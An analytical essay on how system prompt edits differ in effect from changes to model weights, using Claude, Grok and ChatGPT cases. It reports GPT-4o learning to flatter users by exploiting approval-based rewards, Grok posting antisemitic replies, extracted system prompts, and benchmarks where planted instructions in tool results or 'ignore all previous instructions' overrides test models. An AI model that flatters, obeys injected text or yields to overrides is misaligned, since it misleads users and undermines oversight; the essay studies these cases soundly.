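Occasionally a new prompt has an effect so distinctive that we can recognise it even in a bundled release. The prompt for Fable 5.1 includes an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. In the sample answer, Claude declines to draw Sonic, a video game character, and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison typed in the same request, Claude offered him the axolotl in almost the same words. The new weights would be very unlikely to produce that answer without the example, so the reply is strong evidence that Claude copied it. It doesn't show how the new copyright rules affected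 other requests.

### Lines written to correct a habit

Developers often add an instruction to a prompt because the model has been doing the opposite. This creates a problem similar to what epidemiologists call confounding by indication. For example, people who take drugs for high blood pressure often have higher blood pressure than people who don't, because doctors prescribe the drugs to people whose blood pressure is already high.

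Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, compares such instructions to warning signs, which suggest that somebody once did something very stupid. In 2024 he noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's prompt told it not to start responses with "Certainly", and took this as a hint that the model had an annoying habit of doing so. A line against flattery may likewise mean that the model tends to flatter without it. If later training removes the habit, the developer can delete the line without bringing the flattery back.

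Here are some invented rates of flattery for two models:

| | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 40% | 12% |
| New weights | 8% | 5% |

The developer launches the new model and deletes the line, and flattery in the product falls from 12% to 8%. The line had cut the old model's rate by 28 points, and deleting it raises the new model's rate by three points, but the better weights lower flattery by more than that. An observer who sees only the overall fall might conclude that the line had been useless, or even that it had encouraged flattery. Prompt replay could measure the two combinations that users never saw: the old model without the line and the new model with it.

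In an essay republished by O'Reilly, Drew Breunig compared the Claude 3.7 prompt with the May 2025 prompt for Claude 4 and found that the newer one had dropped a rule about counting letters. The older prompt told Claude to number each letter in a word before giving a count, because chatbots were notorious for miscounting. When Breunig asked Claude 4 how many Rs there are in "strawberry", it answered correctly.

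He thinks reinforcement learning in post-training had almost certainly fixed the problem. His test supports the narrower claim that deleting the line did not bring back this particular mistake. The strawberry question was already famous, so the model could have learned the answer from its training text without getting better at counting. Unfamiliar words would be a better test. Running Claude 3.7 without the line would show whether that model needed it.

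The Opus 4.6 prompt told Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", and the Opus 4.7 prompt left this line out. Willison guessed that the new model no longer had the habit of using them. The line stayed in the Opus 4.6 prompt until at least November 2026, which fits his explanation, because that model would still have the habit. But in September the same line appeared in the prompt for Fable 5.1, with the added reason that such words make Claude sound disingenuous.

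Fable 5.1 may have had the habit even if Opus 4.7 did not. Or Opus 4.7 may have had it too, and Anthropic may have deleted the line for some other reason. The published Opus 4.7 prompt uses "genuinely" in one of its instructions. Counting these words in each model's API replies, without a system prompt, would help decide between these explanations, but nobody seems to have published such a count.

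Developers also write instructions for reasons unrelated to the model's habits. The Claude 4 prompt told Claude never to open a response by praising the user's question. Breunig believes OpenAI's trouble with a flattering GPT-4o inspired the line, so it may have been a precaution. Fable 5.1's ban on reproducing song lyrics appeared within days of the news that music publishers were suing Anthropic, and Willison doubts this was a coincidence. A prohibition is therefore some evidence, but far from proof, that the model would have the prohibited habit without the instruction.

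An instruction deleted from the published prompt may still reach the model in unpublished text. The published prompt for Fable 5 said that Claude could end a conversation with an abusive user after a single warning. The Fable 5.1 version omits this, yet when Willison asked the model about it, it described detailed rules for ending conversations and said they came from a separate block of text that follows the core prompt. Chatbots can be wrong about their own instructions, as Grok's contradictory statements in May 2025 showed, but the explanation is consistent with what Anthropic says about unpublished versions. An observer who thought the instruction had been removed might attribute the behaviour to the model's weights when the prompt was still producing it.

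### The brevity instruction in Claude Code

The clearest measurement of a Claude prompt edit concerns a product outside the archive. In its April 2026 account of complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic blamed three changes:

| Change | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
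| Brevity instruction in the system prompt | April 16 to 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes the changes as overlapping, but by these dates only the first two did, from March 26 to April 7. Anthropic added the brevity instruction six days after fixing the bug, although the bug may still have affected users who had not installed the corrected version. The complaints were harder to separate than they appear from the dates, because each change affected different users.

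Anthropic itself struggled to find the causes. At first, neither its tests nor its employees' use of Claude Code reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions. An outsider comparing average quality in March and April would have had little chance of identifying what caused the decline.

The brevity instruction limited Claude to 100 words in final responses and 25 words between tool calls, the steps in which it runs a command or edits a file. Anthropic wrote it to offset Opus 4.7's trained tendency to be verbose. But Anthropic also says this verbosity makes the model smarter on hard problems, so strict limits may have removed some useful reasoning along with the padding. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 received the same limits, although Opus 4.7's verbosity had prompted them.

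The 3% drop that Anthropic measured for both Opus models in its ablations is better evidence than any comparison of dates, but it is hard to interpret. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or give the number of tasks, and 3% could be a relative decline or a fall of three percentage points. If the test had 500 tasks and Claude normally solved 70% of them, the standard error of the difference between two independent runs would be about 2.9 points, so a three-point drop could easily be chance. Seeing the drop in two models makes chance less likely, but testing several lines on several evaluations raises the risk of a false alarm.

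Anthropic also says the instruction harmed coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", which it doesn't identify. The same limit might have been harmless in the previous prompt, or more harmful in another one.

The company has since promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model separately, and to restrict model-specific instructions to the models they are meant for. It also plans to roll out changes gradually if they might reduce Claude's intelligence. A gradual rollout leaves some users on the old version for a while, which would give Anthropic the comparison group that outsiders lack. The company did not say it would publish the results, and its testing promise covers only Claude Code, not the apps whose prompts are in the archive.

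## Does the same edit have the same effect on a different model?

Two days after Grok praised Hitler, Willison wrote a post blaming two lines in xAI's published prompt. He later added an objection from the software developer Ian Bicking, who found the explanation "very credulous" because other models "can't be pushed into racism, Nazism, and ideating rape" by a small change to the system prompt. If Bicking is right about the other models, that may seem to rule out the prompt as the cause.

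An edit can explain why Grok behaved differently on Tuesday than on Monday even if the same edit would have done nothing to Claude or ChatGPT. The models have different weights, which determine how strongly each responds to a given text. According to the update to Willison's post, even if the edit did unlock the behaviour, the fact that it could would suggest a looser approach to safety at xAI than at other companies.

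### A large effect on one model and a small one on another

Here are some invented rates of hateful replies to a fixed list of hostile threads:

| | Old prompt | New prompt | Effect of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 21% | +20 points |
| Model B | 1% | 2% | +1 point |

Suppose Model A's developer makes the edit on Monday night and the chatbot goes wrong on Tuesday. The edit caused this, because Model A would have stayed at 1% without it. If the same edit then has almost no effect on Model B, it still caused Tuesday's trouble, but Model A's weights were necessary too. The interaction is the difference between the edit's effects on the two models, 20 − 1 = 19 points.

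In the table, the rate rises from 1% for Model B with the old prompt to 21% for Model A with the new prompt. The prompt's share of that rise depends on whether the prompt or the weights are changed first. If the prompt is changed first, the rate rises by one point and changing the weights adds the other 19, so the prompt accounts for 5% of the rise. If the weights are changed first, the rate stays at 1% and changing the prompt adds all 20 points, so the prompt accounts for 100%.

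Averaging the two orders would give the prompt 10.5 points and the weights 9.5, but this split would be an accounting convention and not a fact about the models. Similarly, an allergic reaction to peanuts takes both the peanut and the allergy, so it makes no sense to say that the peanut caused 40% of it. A percentage split works only if the edit adds the same number of points to both models, because then the order doesn't matter.

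xAI's statement that the July fault was independent of its language model is reasonable if it means that the company had not changed the model. But the unaffected services all used Grok models, so they can't show whether another company's weights would have resisted the instructions. PolitiFact attributed Grok's repeated incidents to both its training material and its instructions, and it is hard to be more precise without testing other models.

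### How models learn to follow system prompts

Markers show a model where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins, but pretraining gives it little reason to obey one over the other. In post-training, developers can use conversations where the two conflict, such as when the system prompt requires English and the user asks for French. They train the model on replies that follow the system prompt, or reward such replies in reinforcement learning. If the conflicts are varied enough, the model should learn to put the system prompt above the user's message in general, not just to prefer English.

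Eric Wallace and colleagues formalised this ranking in 2024 as the "instruction hierarchy" and fine-tuned models to follow it. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) notes that this training often teaches superficial shortcuts and commonly makes models refuse more often. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on four kinds of conflict and tested it on two others. The gains were inconsistent, even though they used the same basic tasks in training and testing.

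Models also differ in how they receive the system prompt. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, has no separate slot for one, so the software pastes the developer's text into the user's message. Unsurprisingly, Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that labelling a rule as a system instruction made almost no difference to whether the model followed it.

A prompt's effect also depends on the model's default tendencies. Geng and colleagues gave models contradictory rules about length without saying which rule took priority. Qwen 2.5 7B strongly favoured answers of under 50 words, while Llama 3.1 8B favoured answers of over 300. A new line asking for brevity would have much more room to shorten Llama's answers than Qwen's.

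### The same text on several models

In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) told six commercial models what kind of person the user was, such as a socialist, in either the system prompt or the user's message. Each model then described 50 demographic groups, and a classifier scored how negative each description was. For each group, the researchers measured the gap between the most and least negative descriptions across 50 kinds of user, and then averaged these gaps.

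Putting the identity in the system prompt rather than the user's message raised the average gap by 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.127 for GPT-4o, but hardly changed it for GPT-4o mini (−0.003). Only the system prompt contained an instruction to stay true to the user's identity, so the study can't separate the effect of position from the effect of that instruction. But all six models received the same texts, so this flaw doesn't explain why they reacted so differently.

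How the models compared also depended on the task. In a second experiment, the models ranked cases by priority for scarce resources, such as organ transplants. For every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, mentioning an identity in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the baseline than mentioning it in the user's message. But Haiku had shown the second-largest effect of position on its descriptions.

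Geng and colleagues tested direct conflicts between the system prompt and the user. They combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible rules, such as at least ten sentences against fewer than five. They put each rule in the system prompt in turn, which made 1,200 tests. The models followed single rules 75% to 91% of the time. When the rules conflicted, the models followed the system prompt's rule only 10% to 46% of the time, averaged over several versions of the test.

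Two of the additions the researchers tried on six models amount to prompt edits: the sentence "You must always follow this constraint" and guidance about which rule should take priority. The table shows how often the models followed the system prompt's rule over a conflicting one.

| Model | Rule alone | With "must always follow" | With priority guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.1% | 11.8% | 16.9% |
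| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 10.8% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.2% | 31.7% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.3% | 32.6% | 44.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.7% | 49.4% | 42.2% |
| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 63.8% | 36.6% |

The emphatic sentence added about 17 points for GPT-4o and the larger Llama but less than two for Qwen. The priority guidance more than doubled Claude's rate but lowered GPT-4o's by ten points. If we treat the tests as independent, each change has a standard error of at most about two points, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences between models. GPT-4o may have had trouble telling which rule the guidance meant. When the researchers also labelled the rules, its rate rose to 71.4%.

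These models date from 2024. Some newer models follow the system prompt far more often, but models still differ. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested eight open models on 41 pairs of conflicting rules. Each model followed single rules at least 94% of the time. When the rules conflicted, Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt's rule 10% of the time, while the highest-scoring model followed it 96% of the time. Another wording declared the system's configuration locked and above any user input. Compared with the plain rule, it raised the rate by 27 points in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and barely changed it in Llama 3.1 8B.

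Although Llama's obedience is weak, the conflict still leaves a trace inside the model. The researchers could predict which rule would win with 97% accuracy from the network's internal activity just before it replied, compared with 80% from the type of conflict and its wording alone. They also raised obedience from 13% to 53% on four kinds of conflict by adding a fixed vector to that activity, without changing the prompts.

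*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, including several from the companies whose chatbots this history covers. In some tests, an email, web page or other tool result contained a planted instruction, and the model passed if it did not follow that instruction. The system prompt contained no warning about such material, a brief warning or a detailed one.

| Model | No warning | Brief warning | Detailed warning |
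|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT 5.4 | 93.7% | 98.4% | 99.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 31.0% | 63.7% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.6% | 32.4% | 40.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 5.4% | 5.1% | 5.5% |

The warning had no measurable effect on Claude, which passed every test without it, or on Qwen, which failed nearly every test even with it. Grok and DeepSeek make the most useful comparison because they started at almost the same rate. The detailed warning added 58 points for Grok and only 12 for DeepSeek.

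When models start at different pass rates, it is harder to say which responded more to an edit. In tests where the user contradicted the system prompt, McCauley and colleagues strengthened the prompt with clauses such as an order to ignore attempts to override it. Qwen's pass rate rose from 33.1% to 70.6%, and Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 91.9% to 98.8%. Qwen gained far more percentage points, but the edit removed a larger share of Claude's failures (85%, compared with 56% of Qwen's). A model can also respond strongly to one edit and not to another. The warning about tool results greatly changed Grok 4.20's behaviour, but the stronger prompt didn't improve its pass rate (96.4% before, 96.1% after).

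Most of these tests concern formatting, tools or other rules that are fairly easy to check. Tests of political and moral opinions are closer to Grok's case. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compares models under prompts that favour government power, individual rights or neither. Gemma 3 27B's answers shifted strongly in English, Romanian and Chinese, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted the prompts in some languages but not others. Models of different sizes from the same family mostly behaved alike, which may reflect shared training. Size mattered more in the tests by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, where the larger Gemma 4 models gave more weight to the system prompt than the smallest one.

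### Grok's July instructions on other models

Nobody seems to have published a test of Grok's July instructions on other companies' models, so Bicking's claim about those models remains unproven. Kröger and Barkett ran the published Grok 4 prompt only on Grok 4.

Their shorter prompts, which gave a model a religious identity or a belief in a conspiracy theory, nearly always detectably changed the answers of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4. A few sentences can therefore affect other companies' models too, but sounding devout is a much less extreme change than praising Hitler.

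A journalist's experiment was closer in content. According to Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt ‘White Nationalist Tone’ During Experiment*, Hadas Gold tried to get paid versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok to make antisemitic remarks, and eventually got Grok to adopt a "white nationalist tone". She was an ordinary user, and each product had its own system prompt and filters, so Grok's compliance is evidence about its deployed configuration, not specifically about its weights.

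A better test would not be difficult. xAI has quoted the three instructions it blamed, so researchers could send surviving hostile threads to several companies' APIs with and without those instructions. Ideally they would use models from July 2025, because developers may have trained later ones with the Grok scandal in mind. If the other models almost never praised Hitler, Bicking would be right about them, but the instructions could still have caused Grok's posts. If several of them did praise Hitler, he would lose his reason for doubting that the prompt was to blame, and Grok's response would no longer be evidence that xAI was unusually lax.

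### What an edit reveals about a model's training

A bad instruction has a large effect only if the model tends to follow its system prompt and its training has not taught it to resist that instruction strongly enough. Developers usually want models to obey the system prompt, but a model that obeys closely also carries out its developer's mistakes unless training has set firm limits. Grok's behaviour in July may therefore reflect weak safety training, strong obedience or both.

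A harmless instruction can help distinguish these explanations. Suppose a researcher tests a line requiring the present tense and, separately, a line encouraging slurs. A model that follows both is obedient and has no effective limit against slurs. If it uses the present tense but refuses to use slurs, it probably has such a limit. If it ignores both, its refusal may only reflect weak obedience. This is less reassuring, because users may easily manipulate such a model. Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt's rule in at most 2% of conflicts when users told it to ignore all previous instructions.

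Benchmarks in which the system prompt and the user disagree only partly cover the July case, because one of the instructions xAI blamed told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. Obeying the developer could therefore also mean going along with hostile users.

A single model can also follow some kinds of system prompt restrictions more reliably than others. In tests by McCauley and colleagues, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite followed restrictions on topics and opinions 97.9% of the time, but restrictions on which tools it could use only 35.8% of the time. Good results on topic restrictions don't always carry over to other tests. The models in *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) refused only 18% to 58% of requests outside the subject their system prompt allowed.

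Grok's political answers were similarly uneven. According to The Decoder, the New York Times took the answers on social issues that still leaned left in its replay as a sign that system prompts gave Musk little control. That may be right, but the published edits never asked for conservative views on abortion, and a more direct instruction might have worked. Qwen's pass rate more than doubled when McCauley and colleagues strengthened the wording of a rule, so one failed instruction doesn't show that a system prompt can't produce a behaviour.

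Observers can also easily mistake the effect of an older prompt for a trait of the weights. Lucas Hansen, co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that Grok had always been further to the right than other chatbots. But when the Times ran Grok without xAI's editorial instructions, Grok's answers were close to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. Earlier system prompts may therefore explain at least part of the difference Hansen noticed.

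We learn more when an added instruction produces a behaviour than when it fails to, because success shows that the model was capable of the behaviour and that training had not stopped the instruction from producing it. If xAI's account is correct, this was the case when Grok praised Hitler in July 2025. The edit doesn't show whether Grok had learned too much from extremist posts or whether xAI had trained it too little to resist them.

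## What happened when a trained behaviour was treated with a prompt edit?

If xAI's account is right, text in Grok's instructions triggered its antisemitic posts in July 2025. OpenAI has documented two problems that instead started in training, and it used a prompt edit to contain each one. In the first, in April 2025, ChatGPT flattered users so heavily that OpenAI changed the prompt and then the weights within about a day. In the second, which OpenAI explained a year later, its models kept mentioning goblins.

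### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

By late April 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year. For each, developers tested many small training adjustments separately and then combined them. The April update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Its changes included a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

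OpenAI thinks these changes, which had each looked beneficial individually, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery. Users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, so rewarding their approval can reward agreement. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspects that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that GPT-4o then learned to exploit its predictions. He argues that when there are several rewards, reinforcement learning increases whichever is easiest to increase.

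This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and published no test in which it removed the training changes one at a time. In its first and much shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said only that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The problem got through testing because the usual scores looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. The company began the rollout on April 24 and finished the next day. Besides praising people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

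### The prompt edit of April 27

OpenAI edited the prompt late on Sunday, April 27, "to mitigate much of the negative impact quickly", and began rolling back the weights the next day.

OpenAI didn't publish either prompt, but a pseudonymous user, Pliny, got ChatGPT to reveal them. *ChatGPT Personality v2 Change* (2025), a file in CL4R1T4S, Pliny's archive of extracted prompts, shows the two versions side by side. OpenAI replaced instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the users vibe" with instructions to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

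OpenAI confirmed that the "vibe" phrase in ChatGPT's old system prompt had not caused the sycophancy, and other observers said the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) had originally introduced the old prompt as the cause. It quoted Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, who wrote that the company had launched with a "system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had found an antidote. Willison later added a correction, as he also did with Grok that July.

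According to *ChatGPT o3 o4 mini 04 16 2025* (elder-plinius, 2025), the phrase was also in the prompt for two other OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, eight days before the GPT-4o update, but the backlash in late April was about GPT-4o. This is weak evidence by itself, because o3 and o4-mini had different weights from GPT-4o.

The dates make a better argument. Unlike Grok's two texts in July, ChatGPT's old and new weights and its old and new instructions appeared in all four combinations:

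| Period in 2025 | Weights | Personality instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Until April 24 | Earlier version | Match the user's "vibe" |
| April 24 to late April 27 | Update | Match the user's "vibe" |
| Late April 27 to April 28 | Update | Avoid flattery |
| From about April 29 | Earlier version | Avoid flattery |

The boundaries between model versions are blurred because the rollout and the rollback each took about a day. But the prompt in *ChatGPT_4o_04-25-2025* (pliny, 2025), extracted on the day the rollout finished, still had the old wording. If the phrase was there both before and after the update, which changed the model's weights, it can't by itself explain why flattery increased.

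The phrase "match the users vibe" may still have made the update worse, even if it had caused no trouble before, because a model newly trained to please might have followed it more strongly than the earlier version did. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* points out that OpenAI's account also leaves open whether other parts of the prompt changed with the update.

### How much did the edit achieve?

OpenAI has never said how far the edit reduced flattery. Its post describes the engineers' aim of mitigating "much of the negative impact" but gives no rate of flattery for any of the four periods.

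Comparing the second and third rows of the table would isolate the effect of the edit, because both rows use the updated weights and only the instructions differ. The conditions in the third row lasted from late Sunday night until some time on Monday, when OpenAI began switching users back to the earlier weights. From then on, any average over all users mixed the effects of the prompt edit and the rollback.

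Suppose the updated model flattered people in 40% of replies over the weekend, the new instructions cut this to 30%, and the earlier weights with the new instructions flattered people in 10%. Halfway through the rollback, the overall rate would be 20%. Someone who credited the prompt with the whole fall would report an effect of 20 points, when the prompt's true effect was 10.

Users' behaviour was also changing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted on Sunday that the chatbot had become annoying, and people were already sharing screenshots of its most absurd praise. Many of Monday's questions may have been attempts to provoke more of it. In conversations that had started over the weekend, the influence of earlier replies could also have hidden part of the edit's effect.

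About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even an hour's traffic would have given OpenAI plenty of replies, but it had no established way to score them. Lambert quotes Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, as saying that developers should write the tests first and then find a system prompt that passes them. OpenAI did not promise to add sycophancy tests to its launch process until after the rollback.

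Outsiders had even less evidence. Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, said that while the update was live he received at least ten times as many "universal theories of intelligence and consciousness" per day as usual. He called this purely anecdotal, and one person's inbox is too imprecise a measure to show what effect one prompt edit had on a Monday morning.

Tests after the rollback also can't separate the effect of the prompt edit from the effect of restoring the earlier weights. When CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether it thought the reporter was a god, it answered that no evidence supported this in the literal sense. By then ChatGPT probably had both the earlier weights and the new instructions, so either could explain its answer. *openai-chatgpt4o-20250506* (2025), a prompt that another user extracted on May 6, still included an instruction to avoid flattery.

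The earlier weights may also have produced some flattery. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) reports that Altman blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates". The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprinted New York Times investigation, describes warning signs in March, when OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The new instructions may therefore have been reducing flattery in the restored model too.

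OpenAI could still measure how much the edit achieved by replaying prompts on the withdrawn weights with and without it. Outsiders would struggle to do this because the company never gave the update a version name, an omission Lambert regretted at the time.

### A reward for goblins

The second case developed over months, so OpenAI could trace it more thoroughly. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) begins with GPT-5.1, which the company launched in November 2025. After users complained that the model was overfamiliar, OpenAI looked for verbal tics and found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies since the launch, and "gremlin" 52% more common. The models were using the creatures in metaphors, for instance to describe software bugs.

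With GPT-5.4 the increase was larger, and most of it came from one place. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and those who chose "Nerdy" got a system prompt that described a playful mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". From these figures we can calculate how much more common the word was per response:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78.

An outside observer with these numbers would probably have blamed the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI agrees that the prompt partly explained the habit, since it called for "playful use of language". But the passages OpenAI quotes don't mention goblins or any other creature, and the habit had spread to replies written without the prompt.

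OpenAI then examined the training by comparing how each reward signal scored replies to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the replies with those words in 76.2% of the datasets, which nobody had intended.

Training applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but the same weights also produce the replies without it. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in each. If goblins went from 1% to 4% of Nerdy replies, for example, they might have gone from 0.01% to 0.04% of the others. Both increases are fourfold. The second is only 0.03 percentage points, but far more people use ChatGPT without the Nerdy prompt.

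Training on the model's own writing probably strengthened its habit of mentioning creatures. Developers used some of the replies it had generated in reinforcement learning as examples in later training. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found frogs, but most of those mentions were legitimate.

The evidence that the Nerdy reward started the rise in creature mentions is good but indirect. Mentions with and without the prompt could have risen together because of something else in the training. Training the same model twice, with and without the reward, would settle the question, but OpenAI doesn't report having done so. It has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, so if later models mention creatures less, that wouldn't show which change worked.

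### Removing one prompt and adding another

OpenAI edited prompts twice in response to the goblin mentions. In mid-March 2026 it retired the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 Thinking, which reasons before answering, then mentioned goblins less. The company attributes the drop to the retirement. If Nerdy accounted for the same share of goblin mentions in this model, and former Nerdy users then saw goblins as rarely as everyone else, total mentions should have fallen by about two-thirds.

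The Nerdy prompt increased mentions of goblins in a model whose weights already made them more likely. But the problem persisted in GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality and mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause.

Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's programming tool. The model had already been trained, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's system prompt. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*, citing Wired, quotes the start of the instruction: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons". The ban also covers all other creatures unless they are unambiguously relevant to the user's question. According to Futurism's *Creature Feature*, Nik Pash of the Codex team confirmed that the model's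 habit of mentioning goblins was one reason for the instruction.

OpenAI doesn't say how well the instruction worked, but its post makes an independent test easy. It includes a command that launches Codex with GPT-5.5 after deleting every line of the instructions that contains the word "goblins". A researcher could run the same programming tasks many times with and without those lines, and count the mentions of creatures. The weights would be the same in both cases, and unlike the updated GPT-4o, GPT-5.5 was not about to be withdrawn within a day. The researcher would need to check that the deleted lines contained no other important instructions. Counting goblins in ordinary conversations would be less reliable, because many users were asking about them after the publicity.

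### The cause and the remedy are different comparisons

In both of OpenAI's cases, the company first changed the weights from W₀ to W₁ and later changed the prompt from P₀ to P₁. The effect of training under the old prompt is

f(W₁, P₀, C) − f(W₀, P₀, C),

and the effect of the remedy is

f(W₁, P₁, C) − f(W₁, P₀, C).

The second difference can be large regardless of the size of the first. Even if the new instructions had completely ended ChatGPT's flattery on Sunday night, that would not have shown that the old instructions caused it, because a model that follows its system prompt well can suppress a habit from almost any source, including pretraining text.

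If a behaviour stops when a developer deletes a line and changes nothing else, the line was helping to produce that behaviour in that model. xAI's deletion in February 2025, after which Grok named Musk and Trump again, is evidence of this kind, as is the retirement of Nerdy. By contrast, adding a prohibition, as in Codex, shows only that the model can obey it. OpenAI's edit to ChatGPT deleted the "vibe" phrase and added the line against flattery at the same time, so even an accurate measurement of the edit's effect would not have shown whether the old phrase had contributed to the flattery.

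Deleting a prompt also gives only limited evidence about what caused a behaviour. Goblins became rarer once the Nerdy prompt was gone, but training was apparently the reason they were so common under it. A prompt can bring out a habit that it did not create. To find out whether the habit appears without that prompt, researchers have to test the same weights with other prompts and with none, as OpenAI did when it tracked goblins in samples without the Nerdy prompt.

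A suppressed habit can also still appear in any request that doesn't include the suppressing text. OpenAI's command for letting "the creatures run free" would be pointless if the instruction had removed the goblin habit from GPT-5.5's weights. For the same reason, a prompt line against a habit, like those in Anthropic's archive of Claude prompts, can make a model look better trained than it is. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the version of GPT-4o it restored in April 2025 would have flattered people without the new instructions.

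## Do findings about prompt edits carry over to changes in training?

OpenAI used prompt edits to contain habits that came from training. Prompt edits are much quicker than training, so researchers would often like to use them to predict the effects of training for the same trait. For example, if a line about media bias moves Grok's answers to the right, they might want to know whether training Grok to distrust the media would do the same.

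The effect of the prompt edit is f(W₀, P₁, C) − f(W₀, P₀, C), and the effect of training is f(W₁, P₀, C) − f(W₀, P₀, C). These need not be equal, and whether the first predicts the second depends on how the developer gets from W₀ to W₁. The developer could train the model to imitate its own prompted replies, or train it on examples of the behaviour or on documents that present a claim as true. These methods could all aim at the same trait and still produce models that behave differently.

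### Training a model to match its prompted self

Context distillation trains a model to behave without a prompt as it did with the prompt. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method. The paper's prompt contained fourteen conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. The prompt worked fairly well, but it took up space in the context window and every reply required more computation.

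Training the model on the prompt's text would have had a different effect from prompting it with that text. For example, a model given a list of the numbers from 1 to 63 will predict 64 next. Training on the list would make the model assign higher probability to such lists, but wouldn't make it predict 64 at the start of a new text.

Context distillation avoids this by using two copies of the model. The teacher reads the prompt C followed by some other text X, while the student reads only X. Each calculates probabilities for the next token, and training adjusts the student's weights θ to reduce

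L(θ) = D_KL(p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X)).

Here p₀ is the teacher's probability distribution and p_θ is the student's. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are and is zero only when they are identical. If training brought the loss to zero on a set of questions, the trained model without the prompt would answer them just as the original did with it, so the training and the prompt would have equal effects by design.

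The method also works with written instructions. In *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) gave a model instructions and a task, and had it write out its reasoning before answering. They then trained the same model to give that final answer from the task alone. The method can also be used to train a model from worked examples, and on a test of turning questions into database queries, it beat ordinary training on the examples by 9%.

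In practice the match is close but imperfect. Askell and colleagues found that the prompt and the distilled version reduced toxic text by similar amounts, and that people comparing replies preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time. More recently, *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) wrote the effect of the phrase "Let's think step by step" directly into the weights of a small Qwen model. The table shows the model's accuracy on 200 school maths problems, averaged over four runs.

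| | Without the phrase | With the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 40.8% | 59.0% |
| Edited weights | 59.1% | 58.4% |

The new weights reproduce the phrase's effect almost exactly. They also make the phrase redundant, so someone who tested it only on the edited model would conclude that it does nothing. Sixteen worked solutions in the prompt raised the original model's score to 67.4%, so a prompt could improve the model more than this edit did.

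A model trained to imitate a prompted model may match it on the training questions but not elsewhere. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of distilling the same material, including system prompts for medical and safety questions. In the on-policy version, the student model learns from its own replies. This student did better than the usual version on both the test questions and tasks unlike those in training. Since two students of the same prompt can differ on new tasks, the prompt's effect can't accurately predict both.

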